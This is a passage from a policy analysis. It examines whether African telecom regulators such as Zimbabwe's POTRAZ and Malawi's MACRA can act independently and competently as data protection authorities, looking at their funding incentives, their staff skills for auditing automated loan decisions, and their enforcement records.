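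The nearest example is from Singapore, where the Personal Data Protection Commission fined Singtel 25,000 Singapore dollars in 2019 over a flaw in its customer app. Singtel was majority-owned by Temasek, the state investment company. The case shows that a data protection authority housed within a telecom regulator can penalise a state-owned operator. But the fine was tiny for a company of Singtel's size, and a security flaw in an app is less awkward for a government than a dispute over its own use of the company's data.

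POTRAZ's inspections could provide better evidence than any of this. If it published the date and findings of each inspection of NetOne, TelOne and Econet, and the changes it ordered, outsiders could compare how it treats similar faults in state-owned and private companies.

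## Whether licence revenue shapes what the regulator does

State ownership gives a government a financial interest in one operator, while levies and licence fees give the regulator an interest in all of them, including private ones. Critics fear that a regulator funded by operators will hesitate to forbid anything that adds to their income, such as selling customers' location records. Defenders reply that the same money frees the regulator from depending on the finance ministry. Who is right depends on how the regulator calculates its fees and who keeps its surplus and the fines.

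### Where the money comes from

Telecom regulators charge operators licence fees for permission to operate, spectrum fees for the use of radio frequencies, and levies set as a percentage of turnover. They also collect smaller charges for phone numbers and equipment approval. Namibia's communications regulator gets 53% of its revenue from spectrum, 39.2% from levies on telecom companies and 5.9% from levies on broadcasters, according to The Brief (2025). Its levy is capped at 1% of turnover, the same rate that Ethiopia's authority charges on gross income.

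Only the levy rises and falls with an operator's sales. A spectrum fee depends on the frequencies the company holds, so the regulator loses none of that income when the company stops selling a data product. Based on the Namibian figures, a ruling about data could affect less than half of the regulator's income.

Zimbabwe's telecom regulator, POTRAZ, has at times collected far more than it spent. In the first nine months of 2017 it took in US$22.7 million and spent US$12.8 million, according to NewsDay's *Telecoms regulatory authority holds maiden AGM* (2017). It also held US$83.7 million in retained income, about five years of spending at that rate. That balance is hard to reconcile with section 20 of the country's Postal and Telecommunications Act, under which any yearly surplus goes to the Universal Service Fund, which pays to extend service to places that operators neglect.

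Operators also pay a share of their gross revenue into that fund, which POTRAZ manages, and part of it helped the government buy the mobile operator Telecel. According to Techzim's *POTRAZ says it has no record of $10 million Telecel acquisition loan* (2016), Zimbabwe's Auditor General found that loans made without Treasury approval had gone towards a 60% stake in the company. POTRAZ's acting director general replied that the regulator had no record of funding the purchase. The following February, the ICT minister told a parliamentary committee that the fund had helped to pay for it and was entitled to buy shares in companies (Techzim (2017)).

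Econet, Telecel's largest competitor, had already asked what had happened to the US$43 million it had paid into the fund. POTRAZ answered that it was accountable to the government, not to contributors (NewsDay, 2014). If POTRAZ's denial over Telecel was accurate, it did not control the fund it was supposed to manage.

In Malawi the surplus goes to the government. Daud Suleman, then MACRA's director general, told reporters in May 2024 that the regulator had made a "profit" of 5 billion kwacha in 2021–22, which it paid over as a dividend, then 9 billion and 13 billion in the next two years (Andsen, in *MACRA lost US$ 20 million through court disputes over RAS*). The *Communications Act* (MalawiLII, 2016) also gives the Treasury a permanent seat on MACRA's board, so the Treasury takes part in decisions that determine the size of a surplus it benefits from.

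### What a data ruling costs the regulator

Suppose a regulator charges a levy at rate *t* on turnover, and an operator earns *R* a year from a product that misuses personal data. If the regulator orders the operator to stop the product, the regulator loses *t* × *R* a year in levy income.

Ethiopia's 1% levy rate is real, but the product, its sales and the fine in this example are invented. An operator earns 200 million birr a year by selling lenders a credit score based on whom its subscribers call. If the regulator bans the score and fines the operator 10 million birr, it loses 2 million birr a year in levies.

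| Who keeps the levy | Who keeps the fine | Regulator's income, first year | Regulator's income over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Treasury | −2 million | −10 million |
| Regulator | Regulator | +8 million | 0 |
| Treasury | Treasury | 0 | 0 |

The first row is the case that worries critics. In the second, the regulator instead gains from acting until the lost levies exceed the fine, which here takes five years. But a regulator that keeps both levies and fines would gain more by fining the operator and letting the product continue. It would also gain most from looking for breaches by companies that can afford large fines, and would have no financial reason to investigate a ministry that cannot be fined.

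In the last row, the regulator has nothing to gain or lose, but the treasury still loses the levy and probably some tax, so any pressure to go easy on the operator would come from the finance ministry. Malawi is close to this position even though MACRA collects the levies itself. MACRA has 13 billion kwacha to spare, so losing some levy income would reduce the government's dividend long before MACRA had to cut inspectors.

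The amounts are also small. If the hypothetical operator had a total turnover of 40 billion birr, it would pay 400 million in levies, and the ban would reduce the levies by half a percent. Such a loss seems unlikely to decide a case. The incentive would be stronger if a ruling affected a whole line of business, such as a general ban on lending based on phone records.

MACRA's record shows that a regulator with an interest in operators' turnover can still act against them. In July 2026 it ordered Malawi's two mobile operators, Airtel and TNM, to compensate customers (Richard, 2026, *MACRA orders Airtel, TNM to compensate customers*). Some years earlier it fined Airtel 820 million kwacha for having too few local shareholders (Nyasa Times, *Macra fines Airtel Malawi K820m for failing to comply with Communications Act*). Tech Africa News reports that MACRA has also revised its spectrum fees on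 the grounds that excessive charges deter investment and keep prices high. These decisions count against the idea that MACRA simply protects its income. But the two penalties do not test the incentive in the example, because neither closed a profitable service.

A turnover levy can affect privacy more directly, because the regulator has to check what operators earn. MACRA spent US$6 million on a Revenue Assurance System to do this and announced in May 2024 that it was running. Suleman said the system would show how operators generate revenue, so that MACRA received its full percentage, and would give MACRA evidence about dropped calls. He said it was the same project that people had mistaken for a spying machine ten years earlier, and that MACRA would not dare to spy on operators' networks.

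Revenue checks may not require information about individual subscribers, since totals of calls and data would often be enough. Still, the levy gives MACRA a reason to want access to operators' systems, and a regulator funded by spectrum fees would not have that reason. In the Kimu case, the High Court stopped an earlier request for call records.

### Paid licences for data controllers

Data protection brings the regulator a new group of licence-fee payers. The Government of Zimbabwe's *Statutory Instrument 155 of 2024* (2024), which the ICT minister issued in consultation with POTRAZ, requires data controllers to hold a licence and renew it every year. The fee depends on how many people's data they process.

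| Tier | People whose data the controller processes | Yearly fee |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 to 1,000 | US$50 |
| 2 | 1,001 to 100,000 | US$300 |
| 3 | 100,001 to 500,000 | US$500 |
| 4 | More than 500,000 | US$2,500 |

Applicants in the top three tiers also pay US$30 to apply. Processing for personal, family or household purposes is exempt. Processing for law enforcement, journalism, history or archives is also exempt, but controllers who process data for these purposes must still register. The rules are unclear about the smallest organisations, since no tier covers fewer than 50 people. They are clearer about the government, because the application form has a box for ministries, although Veritas thinks ministries do not need a licence.

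Training a data protection officer often costs a data controller more than the licence. Every controller must appoint an officer, who has to take an approved certification course. The scheduled price for a Zimbabwean is US$1,250, plus US$30 to apply. A church with 300 members on its computer would pay US$50 for its licence and US$1,280 to train an officer at that price. POTRAZ has to provide the training together with a university or an accredited institution, and charges other trainers US$5,000 a year for accreditation. Bulawayo24's *Call for transparency and Stakeholder Consultation on New Cyber and Data Protection* (2024), an opinion piece, complained that the rules affect schools, churches and non-profit organisations, and that there had been little or no consultation with them.

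Unlike a turnover levy, these fees give POTRAZ little financial reason to tolerate a profitable practice. A mobile operator with millions of subscribers pays US$2,500 however much it earns from their data. POTRAZ's fee income depends on how many organisations hold a licence. Renewing a licence is quick and brings in money, whereas investigating a hospital's records can take weeks and earns nothing. Staff may therefore spend their time on registration, and the authority may present the number of licences as proof of enforcement.

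The penalties also give licensing a high priority. A club that lets its licence lapse without good reason faces up to seven years in prison, the same maximum as a company that makes unlawful automated decisions about people. Bulawayo24's *Data crackdown looms* (2026) reports that POTRAZ was still pursuing organisations without a licence in March 2026, a year after the deadline for obtaining one. Its mandatory inspections did not begin until September 2026.

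This sequence fits the displacement argument, but it would also make sense if the authority first needed to know whom to inspect. CybAfriqué's *Your data commission is looking for you* argues for starting with registration. A new authority has no list of data controllers, and a company register does not show what firms do with personal information. Waiting for complaints works badly where few people know their rights. Registration gives the authority a rough list of controllers and an income.

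The usefulness of the census depends on what the authority asks. Zimbabwe's form covers the applicant's type of business, the sensitive data it holds, where it keeps the data and how it protects them. The form has no question about whether the applicant uses software to make decisions about people. A bank that scores borrowers automatically could complete it without mentioning this, although the regulations separately require controllers to notify POTRAZ of all their processing. Adding a question about automated decisions would help POTRAZ find the systems most likely to need inspection.

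The EU abandoned general registration for a related reason. Its 1995 directive required data controllers to notify the authorities of their processing, which created costs but did not always improve protection, according to the GDPR's preamble. Controllers now keep their own records and produce them on request. This system depends on the authority having enough investigators to request the records, and few African authorities do.

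The licence revenue is probably too small to change POTRAZ's priorities as a whole. It would take about 7,600 Tier 2 renewals to raise a tenth of POTRAZ's revenue for nine months of 2017. The revenue could matter much more to a data protection department that has to justify its staffing to a telecom regulator's management. Managers who judge the department by what it earns will favour registration and training over investigations.

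Malawi is preparing a narrower scheme. MACRA's *Call for Written Submissions on Proposed Registration Fees* (2026) proposes fees only for controllers and processors "of significant importance", meaning those with data on more than 10,000 residents or data important to the country's economy, society or security. The yearly fee would rise with turnover from 50,000 to 7 million kwacha. Ministries, public schools and hospitals would pay the minimum.

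MACRA describes this as proportionate because larger organisations pay more, but they would pay much less as a share of turnover. A firm earning just over 50 million kwacha would pay 700,000, or 1.4%, while one earning 50 billion would pay 5 million, or 0.01%. Firms objected to the added cost, and *Proposed data fees trigger firms' panic* (Phiri, 2026) reported that the charges were due to start on 1 September. Daniel Chiwoni, MACRA's head of data protection, told a consultation meeting that the authority would hear from everyone before settling the fees, since some participants wanted changes (allAfrica's *Malawi*, 2026).

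Registration fees would bring MACRA more money than penalties, even if it kept every penalty. Three companies in the top band would together pay 21 million kwacha a year, more than the 20 million kwacha maximum administrative penalty under the Data Protection Act. By comparison, MACRA's fine on Airtel over its shareholders grew by 20 million kwacha every fortnight until the company complied.

### Fee income as a source of independence

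Separate authorities that depend on a ministry for their budget show why a regulator might want to collect its own fees. Fees from data controllers suit this purpose better than telecom levies. They come from thousands of organisations, so no single company can threaten the authority by withholding payment, and a fixed charge does not depend on how profitably anyone uses data. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office has long relied on annual fees from data controllers for its data protection work, and it passes its fines to the treasury, apart from a capped amount for legal costs. This gives it a steady income and little financial reason either to impose fines or to avoid them.

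A new commission could charge the same fees, as one could have in Ethiopia. The telecom regulator's advantage is its other income, which can pay for inspectors before any data controller registers.

Fee income does not remove the government's influence either. Ministers issue the fee regulations in both Zimbabwe and Malawi, so a government can reduce the regulator's income without asking parliament for a smaller budget. A regulator with spare cash can also attract ministries that are short of money, and may find it hard to refuse their ministers. Nyasa Times' *MACRA bankrolled broke ministry for a year* describes MACRA paying 66 million kwacha of a ministry's bills. A former Treasury spokesman said this broke the rules on surplus income, which by law then had to go to the government's main account.

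A parliament could reduce these risks by reserving data controllers' fees for data protection work and requiring the regulator to publish separate accounts for it. The accounts would also show whether the fees were being spent on investigators or on more registration.

### Nigeria's fine on MTN

The best-known African example of a very large fine comes from Nigeria. In October 2015 the telecom regulator, the Nigerian Communications Commission, fined the mobile operator MTN 1.04 trillion naira, then about US$5.2 billion, for failing to disconnect about 5.2 million SIM cards that were not properly registered. The rules set a penalty of 200,000 naira for each card.

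The commission reduced the fine to 780 billion naira that December. In June 2016 MTN settled for 330 billion, less than a third of the original amount, payable to the federal government over three years. It also apologised and promised to list its shares on the Nigerian stock exchange.

The original fine is strong evidence that depending on operators for money does not always make a regulator timid. The commission collected an annual levy from MTN, the country's largest operator, and still imposed a penalty that threatened the company's business. The commission was also enforcing something the security services wanted, since unregistered SIM cards made it harder to identify callers during the war against Boko Haram. MTN's offence was collecting too little information about its customers, and a regulator that punishes this may be much less willing to punish an operator for collecting too much.

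The fine may have been reduced because it was disproportionate or because MTN had threatened a legal challenge. But the government that stood to receive the money also depended on MTN for taxes, jobs and investment, which a crippling penalty would have put at risk. The levy example leaves out the later revenue the state loses when a fine is large enough to damage the company. Sending fines to the treasury stops the regulator from profiting from them, but it gives the government a reason to take part in negotiating the amount.

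### The Minerals Management Service

The United States has tried separating revenue from regulation in offshore oil. The Interior Department created the Minerals Management Service in 1982. The agency leased seabed to oil companies and collected their royalties, and it also enforced safety rules on their rigs. It brought in an average of about US$13 billion a year, most of which went to the treasury, states and Native American tribes rather than to the agency.

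On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed eleven workers and caused a huge oil spill. Within a month the interior secretary, Ken Salazar, ordered the Minerals Management Service split into separate bodies for leasing, safety and revenue. The national commission that investigated the disaster concluded in 2011 that the pursuit of revenue had come at the expense of safety oversight. For telecom regulators the case suggests that sending licence revenue to the treasury does not stop it from influencing the regulator, because political leaders may still value an agency for the money it raises and judge its managers accordingly.

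Christopher Carrigan, a scholar of regulation at George Washington University, challenges this explanation in *Structured to Fail?* (2017). He compares US federal agencies that only regulate with those that also have other missions. Agencies with several missions perform worse on average, but he doubts that their structure is the whole cause, since governments may give several missions to agencies whose work is already difficult or politically contested.

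His study of the Minerals Management Service gives two reasons to doubt that royalty collection caused the agency's weak safety rules. The staff who collected royalties worked largely apart from those who oversaw drilling. Congress and successive presidents also wanted more offshore oil, so the agency's emphasis on production followed what elected politicians asked of it, and an independent safety agency would have faced the same demand. The department's inspector general also found that some safety inspectors in Louisiana had accepted meals and sports tickets from oil companies, a form of capture that could happen in an agency that collected no revenue.

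Carrigan also argues that separation has costs. Two missions that need the same information or affect the same decisions may work better in one agency, even if they sometimes conflict. Leasing seabed and judging whether drilling there is safe are closely connected in this way. Licensing a mobile operator and protecting its subscribers' data overlap too, so his reasoning gives some support for having one agency do both within telecoms, but not for having it oversee hospitals and other data controllers outside the sector.

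His doubts about structure apply to any plan to separate the two roles. If Malawi moves data protection out of MACRA, the new authority will not lose levies when it bans a data product. But the Treasury will still receive MACRA's surplus and the operators' taxes, and it will probably have a say in the new authority's budget.

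## Whether a telecom regulator has the skills to judge data use and AI

Even a well-funded, independent regulator needs staff who can work out what a piece of software did to someone and whether the law allowed it. Telecom regulators employ lawyers, economists and engineers, and some of their knowledge is useful in data protection, though how much depends on the complaint.

### What the work requires

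Investigating an automated decision takes at least four skills. The table is a general picture, since agencies differ.

| Skill | What a telecom regulator usually has | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy law | Lawyers who write licences, hold hearings and defend decisions in court | Experience with consent, purpose limits and rights over automated decisions |
| Auditing automated decisions | Staff who check operators' billing and revenue | Practice in tracing one person's case through a model |
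| Testing a model for error and bias | Economists and engineers who sample call quality and build cost models | Machine learning specialists, and methods for comparing errors between groups |
| Security forensics | Network engineers, sometimes a national cyber incident team | Experience with systems outside telecoms, such as hospital databases |

Security is the part of this work that best matches a telecom regulator's existing skills. Malawi's regulator, MACRA, houses the national computer emergency response team, and Eswatini's communications commission enforces security standards for critical infrastructure. Zimbabwe's 2021 Act states its object as increasing cybersecurity. Mutiro, in a University of Pretoria journal, takes this wording as a sign that the government meant to invest in cybersecurity, not data protection.

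Security and data protection overlap, but a security specialist mostly asks whether outsiders can get at the data, while many complaints are about what the data controller does with data it keeps secure. MACRA's early training leaned towards security. At a workshop for banks, insurers and fintech companies in Blantyre in October 2025, it stressed strong authentication and the duty to appoint data protection officers, according to Tech Africa News' *MACRA Intensifies Data Protection Compliance Efforts in Malawi’s Financial Sector* (2025).

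### A loan refused by an app

Suppose a market trader in Mutare, in eastern Zimbabwe, applies for a US$200 loan through a lender's phone app, which rejects her application within seconds. When she installed the app, it asked for access to her contacts, text messages and location. She complains to the regulator, POTRAZ.

An investigator could start with POTRAZ's own files. MISA Zimbabwe points out that section 20 of the 2021 Act calls for authorisation where processing carries a high risk to people's rights, and that section 23 makes POTRAZ keep a public register of automatic processing. If the lender needed authorisation and never sought it, POTRAZ can prove a breach without examining the model.

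If the paperwork is in order, POTRAZ has to establish whether a person made the decision. The lender may say that an employee confirmed it. MISA Zimbabwe considers human involvement immaterial in a similar case, where a call-centre agent tells a customer about a refusal but can only repeat the computer's output. POTRAZ could test the lender's claim by asking for a month of logs, which would show that the review was a formality if reviewers spent six seconds on each refusal and never reversed one.

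POTRAZ would next have to find out what the app collected. An engineer can install it on a test phone and record what it sends, which is routine work for network specialists. Encryption may hide the contents, so POTRAZ would also have to demand the lender's server records. Its lawyers would then decide whether a lender needs someone's whole contact list to assess a US$200 loan.

To explain the refusal itself, POTRAZ needs the model version the lender was using that day and the trader's data as it stood then. An analyst reruns the trader's application, checks that the score matches, and changes one input at a time. If her score jumps when the analyst removes her contacts, they counted against her. If the lender has retrained its model without keeping a copy of the old one, POTRAZ can't run this check, so it would have to require lenders to keep old versions before any complaint arrives.

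Testing the model for error and bias is harder. In this invented example, the lender has a thousand urban and a thousand rural applicants.

| | Urban | Rural |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay a loan | 800 | 600 |
| Approved | 800 | 500 |
| Approved, and repay | 720 | 450 |
| **Approved applicants who repay** | 90% | 90% |
| **Good borrowers refused** | 80 of 800 (10%) | 150 of 600 (25%) |
| **Bad borrowers approved** | 80 of 200 (40%) | 50 of 400 (12.5%) |

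The lender can truthfully say that its approvals are equally reliable in both groups. Yet a rural applicant who would have repaid is two and a half times as likely to be refused as an urban one. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 that when groups repay at different rates, an imperfect model cannot make all three percentages equal. Zimbabwe's Act sets no acceptable error rate, so POTRAZ would have to choose which percentage matters most.

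The lender's records also don't show whether refused applicants would have repaid, because they never got a loan. An inexperienced team might examine only the approved loans, find a 90% repayment rate in both groups and clear the lender. A better team might make the lender approve a small random sample of people it would normally refuse, or ask a credit bureau whether refused applicants borrowed elsewhere and repaid. The economists who work on interconnection prices could learn to do this, but they have no reason to in their current job.

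Finally, POTRAZ would have to choose a remedy, such as a proper human review or a ban on using contact lists, and give reasons that survive an appeal, which telecom lawyers already know how to do.

A regulator will be able to decide many complaints without examining an AI model. In 2021 Nigeria's IT agency fined a digital lender 10 million naira in a case involving messages sent to borrowers' contacts, and the recipients could show the agency the messages. A regulator with good lawyers and no data scientists can deal with conduct like this, but it would struggle with a lender that uses an unfair model and has its paperwork in order. Such lenders will become more common as companies learn what the paperwork requires.

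### Biometric data

At the Ethiopian hearing, Getachew Girma, the legal director of a state biotechnology institute, asked how a telecom regulator could regulate biometric data. Endale reported that the bill also covered medical, genetic and financial data, and the same question applies to those.

A face or fingerprint system can accept an impostor or reject the right person, and its operator sets a threshold that makes one error rarer and the other more common. On a welfare payment system, a stricter threshold keeps out more fraudsters but also turns away more farmers whose fingerprints have worn down. An authority regulating such a system needs to measure both error rates among the people who will use it and form a view on who should bear the mistakes. Registering SIM cards gives a telecom regulator experience of collecting identity data on a large scale, but little reason to measure how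 often registration wrongly turns people away.

A new Ethiopian commission would have started with no more knowledge of fingerprints than the telecom regulator had. Kenya's separate authority opened in November 2020 but did not publish its guidance note on biometric data until the financial year ending June 2025. Getachew's question therefore supports giving specialist sectors a role, as Cenfri proposes, more than it supports creating a separate authority.

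### Staff and budgets

Kenya's data protection commissioner publishes the most useful staffing figures. *A Look into DPA Strategies in the African Continent* (King'ori and Dorwart, 2022) reports that the office had 10 staff in 2021, although the Public Service Commission had approved 92 posts, 57 of them technical. The office then expected a 76% shortfall in resources. In the year to June 2025, according to the *Report of the Auditor-General on Office of the Data Protection Commissioner*, two employees had disabilities, about 2% of the workforce. That implies roughly 100 staff, about ten times as many as in 2021.

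In that year the office had a budget of 860.3 million shillings, spent 204.8 million on staff and filled 12 new posts. It reviewed 76 data protection impact assessments, the routine work closest to the loan case. The deputy commissioners for compliance and for complaints both hold a professional certificate in auditing information systems. The government is now looking for a new commissioner, who must have a relevant degree such as data science, law or information technology, a master's degree and ten years' experience, according to Capital FM's *PSC begins search for new Data Protection Commissioner*. A designated telecom regulator usually has a director chosen to run telecoms.

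Kenya also uses accredited outside auditors, so the office doesn't have to employ every kind of specialist, but the companies have to pay for the audits. The office carried out 46 audits and inspections against a target of 50, partly because some companies could not afford them. Its next five-year plan needs 12.6 billion shillings and is 3.7 billion short, according to Citizen Digital's *Kenya strengthens data governance with new ODPC strategic plan*. The 8.9 billion it expects to have averages about 1.8 billion a year, which is still about twice its 2024/25 budget.

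South Africa's Information Regulator will have R140.3 million in 2026/27, about five times what it had in 2018/19, according to its *2026/2027 Annual Performance Plan* (2026). Only R22.4 million of this is for data protection. The rest pays for administration, public education and enforcement of the access to information law. Salaries take R21.4 million of the data protection money, which leaves less than R1 million for everything else, such as hiring an expert to test an AI model.

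The Information Regulator's workload is growing faster than its budget. Its *Annual Performance Plan 2025/2026* (2025) records 1,727 reports of security breaches in 2024/25 and forecasts 2,500 for the following year, about ten every working day. *InfoReg accelerates digital projects despite budget constraints* (Malinga, 2025) reports that in March 2025 the chief executive planned to add staff despite the lack of money. The 2026/27 plan still lists too few staff, poor retention, low morale and a "lack of capacity to keep up with the pace of technological advancements" among the regulator's weaknesses. Its chairperson, Pansy Tlakula, said the regulator trains privacy experts whom private companies then hire on better pay. Kenya's office also reports difficulty keeping staff.

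A telecom regulator should have an advantage in skills. MACRA gave its government a dividend of 13 billion kwacha, so it could presumably pay a data scientist more than South Africa's authority can, but whether it does is unknown. Neither MACRA nor POTRAZ appears to publish how many people work on data protection or what the work costs, so nobody outside can compare them with Kenya's office.

MACRA has a head of data protection, Daniel Chiwoni, and support from the World Bank. Onyeagoro reports that the Bank renewed this support in March 2026 and that Tim Kelly, who led its delegation, promised technical assistance and training. The support covers critical infrastructure, legal frameworks, data protection systems and regional cybersecurity. Onyeagoro gives no sum of money or number of posts. MACRA plans to make both the DPA and the computer emergency response team independent. If they become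 separate institutions, Malawi's privacy investigators and cyber incident specialists will no longer share an employer and will need an agreement to work together.

POTRAZ leaves much of the first-line work to the data protection officers it requires organisations to appoint. These officers oversee internal audits, manage impact assessments and coordinate breach reports, according to Bulawayo24. This puts someone with basic training in thousands of organisations, which no regulator could do with its own staff. But the officers work for the organisations they check, so in the loan case POTRAZ would receive an assessment managed by the lender's own officer, and would need someone able to tell whether it was any good.

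### UNESCO's assessment of Zimbabwe

Hiring such a person is difficult in Zimbabwe. UNESCO's AI readiness assessments examine a country's laws, economy, education, research and infrastructure. According to MISA Zimbabwe, the assessment of Zimbabwe found persistent gaps in legal harmonisation, coordination between institutions, infrastructure and human capital. MISA Zimbabwe concludes that the country is at an early stage. We Are Tech Africa's *Zimbabwe Partners with UNESCO on AI Strategy* cites a July 2025 assessment report that also found a shortage of finance and a lack of research capacity, made worse by skilled people leaving the country.

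These findings are about the whole country and do not measure the skills of POTRAZ's staff. CIPESA's *Zimbabwe's National AI Strategy* cites Zimbabwe's score of 0 for governance in the 2024 Global Index on Responsible AI, but that score does not measure them either. It predates the 2026 strategy and probably reflects missing policies more than missing skills.

The shortage of AI specialists does support the case for a single agency. Germany concentrated its specialists in the Bundesnetzagentur partly because it had too few to divide among several agencies, and Zimbabwe has far fewer. But Zimbabwe's AI strategy could still divide them. According to African Law Matters, the strategy proposes the National Digital Regulatory Committee as the AI regulator without establishing it in law. Zimbabwe's AI specialists could end up advising a committee that has no legal powers instead of POTRAZ, which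 does.

### Independence without capacity

MISA Zimbabwe regards independence as essential and argues that authorities also need capacity. It bases this argument on the laws of seven southern African countries and on interviews with specialists and officials. Besides a lack of independence, it identifies technical, political and administrative obstacles.

During the Covid-19 pandemic, South Africa's health department built a database for tracing infected people and their contacts. The rules required the department to destroy it within six weeks of the end of the emergency, or make it anonymous for research. The Information Regulator asked the department to confirm that it had done so, with a report from an outside security firm. The department defied the regulator, which eventually issued an enforcement notice with the force of a court order.

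The regulator was independent, and it made up for its lack of forensic staff by asking for an outside expert's report. It was stopped by a department that would not answer. Technical help would have made no difference, and a telecom regulator subject to ministerial directions would have been in a weaker position to insist on an answer. The case supports MISA Zimbabwe's claim that independence is not sufficient, but it does not support giving up independence to gain capacity.

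In the loan complaint, skill may matter more than independence. Ministers have little reason to care whether a trader in Mutare gets US$200, so a POTRAZ with good analysts could serve her better than a fully independent commission without any. A country's best choice of regulator therefore depends partly on which complaints it expects. Data protection authorities get both kinds, and a government that wants to use AI in its welfare system will produce cases that need both technical skill and political independence.

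### Why effort drifts to what is easy to count

An agency with skilled staff may still not use them on difficult cases. Mathias Dewatripont, Ian Jewitt and Jean Tirole explained part of the reason in *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part II* (1999), a theory of government agencies with several tasks. Officials seldom earn bonuses for good results, but they care about their reputation because it affects promotion and their next job. Outsiders judge an official's ability from results, which also depend on effort and luck. Effort on a task is therefore useful for officials' careers only if the result will change what outsiders think of them.

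In a simplified version, the result of each task is the official's ability, plus effort, plus random noise. If ability has a variance of 1 and task *i* has noise with variance *v<sub>i</sub>*, the gain in reputation from one more unit of effort on that task is:

(1 / *v<sub>i</sub>*) ÷ (1 + the sum of 1 / *v* over all the official's tasks)

Suppose the noise variance is 1 for issuing licences, because anyone can count them, and 9 for investigating algorithms, because a good investigation may find nothing and outsiders cannot easily tell it from a lazy one. An official who only investigates gains 0.10 per unit of effort. An official who does both gains 0.05 per unit of effort spent investigating and 0.47 per unit spent licensing. Adding licensing therefore halves the reward for investigating, and effort spent on licensing earns nine times as much.

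The drift towards licensing requires only a difference in noise between the two jobs. The reward for investigating halves only if outsiders also treat ability at both jobs as the same thing, because they can then learn most of what they want to know from a good licensing record. If they saw the two abilities as unrelated, investigating would still earn 0.10. Officials who say that a good telecom regulator will make a good data regulator are therefore relying on the assumption under which the merger most weakens the incentive to investigate.

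The model leaves out professional pride and the law, which both make people take on hard cases. Drift is also common in separate authorities, which likewise register people, run awareness campaigns and count both. King'ori and Dorwart found that most African authorities had concentrated on registrations and authorisations, and suggested that the cost of formal investigations might explain it. Cape Verde's separate commission had issued 1,307 authorisations since 2015 and published no fines.

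A telecom regulator is also responsible for network coverage, dropped calls and spectrum sales, which are easy to measure and which ministers and the public notice. A director choosing between hiring a radio engineer and a machine learning specialist can expect more credit for better coverage than for an investigation that most people will never hear of.

Separate targets for simple and complex cases can reduce the drift toward easy ones. South Africa's regulator aims to finish on time 70% of simple complaints and 50% of complex ones under the country's access to information law, so staff cannot meet the second target by closing easy files. A telecom regulator could do the same for data protection, with a separate target for cases that involve automated decisions.

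### Whether expertise passes between teams

Agencies already hold most of the evidence needed to test the claim that telecom staff help with data protection. Time sheets would show how many hours engineers, economists and incident response staff spent on data cases. Case files would show who examined an app, who ran a model and whether the agency paid an outside consultant for work its own staff were supposed to be able to do. If the data protection unit buys in forensics just as a separate authority would, it gains little expertise from being part of the telecom regulator.

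Help from the regulator's telecom side should first improve how it handles complaints about phone companies. To justify putting hospitals and lenders under the same regulator, that help would also have to lead to faster investigations in those sectors or decisions that courts uphold more often. A comparison with Kenya's data protection office on similar complaints would be useful if it accounted for the difference in staff numbers.

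A practical exercise could show more about the regulators' skills than the records do. Researchers could create a file for an invented lender with a known fault, such as the wrongly refused rural borrowers in the table, and give it to teams at POTRAZ, MACRA, Kenya's office and South Africa's Information Regulator. They would record which documents each team asked for, whether it noticed that refused applicants were missing from the repayment data, and whether it found the fault. POTRAZ and MACRA could do the exercise twice, once with the data protection unit alone and once with different staff, a matching file and telecom colleagues free to help. Comparing the two results would directly measure what the larger agency adds.

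## What the enforcement records show

Nobody has yet run an exercise like that, so the best evidence on how telecom regulators and separate authorities perform is their record so far. Kenya's separate authority has by far the longest list of decisions. But a case from Eswatini bears more directly on the argument about independence, because a telecom regulator there fined a public body.

### Where the decisions are

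DataHub Africa's *Explore Africa's Data Protection Determinations*, an online database, holds more than 360 decisions by regulators and courts in eight countries. Over 300 are from Kenya, and the remaining 60 or so are from Nigeria, South Africa, Uganda, Tanzania, Ghana, Angola and Eswatini. Eswatini is the only one of the eight whose data protection authority is housed within its telecom regulator.

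Much of Kenya's lead in listed cases comes from differences in what regulators publish. The country's data commissioner posts each determination as a free document with the evidence, reasoning and remedy, as DataHub Africa explains in a note on its coverage. South Africa's regulator mostly issues media statements, Nigeria's commission has no public collection of decisions, and Ghana and Uganda offer nothing comparable. Many French-speaking authorities publish only in French. A country with few listed cases may therefore have an inactive regulator or one that publishes little of its work.

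| Authority | Inspections and investigations | Published decisions | Best-known sanction | Action against public bodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Telecom-housed** | | | | |
| Côte d'Ivoire (ARTCI) | Inspections in five cities | Some, mostly in French | Order to Yango to delete recordings, 2023 | None known |
| Eswatini (Communications Commission) | Its own investigations and breaches that companies report | A handful | Fine of E150,000, 2023 | That fine, on a public accident fund |
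| Zimbabwe (POTRAZ) | Mandatory inspections from September 2026 | None known | None known | Government among inspection priorities |
| Malawi (MACRA) | Workshops for each industry | None known | None known | None known |
| Ethiopia (Communications Authority) | Registration portal | None known | None known | None known |
| **Separate** | | | | |
| Kenya | Complaints and its own investigations | Most of the 300 | Fine of 5 million shillings on Oppo, 2022 | Few |
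| Nigeria | Investigations of whole sectors | No public collection | Penalty of US$32.8 million on Meta, 2025 | Inquiry into universities and colleges, 2026 |
| South Africa | Compliance reports on 14 days' notice | Media statements | Fine of R5 million on the justice department, 2023 | Fines on two departments and a municipality |

### What the telecom regulators have done

ARTCI began by approving companies' proposed data processing. Its *Decision No.2015-0079* (2015), for example, approved processing by the West African arm of the commodity trader Cargill. By 2023 companies were preparing for inspections. That April the country's main employers' federation, CGECI (2023), ran a course on what ARTCI could demand, how to prepare for a visit and how to appeal. ARTCI (2024) describes inspection missions in Abidjan, Korhogo, Bouaké, San Pédro and Yamoussoukro, covering banks, insurers, hotels,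 health companies and firms that run public services under concession. The course lends some weight to this account, since employers seldom train staff for inspections they don't expect.

In its best-known case, ARTCI, Ivory Coast's telecom regulator, found that the ride-hailing company Yango had recorded conversations inside vehicles without authorisation. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued ruling in investigation into YANGO on unauthorised audio recording of communications*, the decision of 23 August 2023 ordered the company to switch off the recording feature immediately and to block and delete the audio. DataGuidance's *Ivory Coast* instead reports a warning and a formal notice to deactivate the whole app. The narrower order fits the offence better. Either way, a telecom regulator acted against a company outside the telecom industry, which critics of giving telecom regulators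 this role doubt they will do. ARTCI did not announce the decision until 8 November, eleven weeks after making it.

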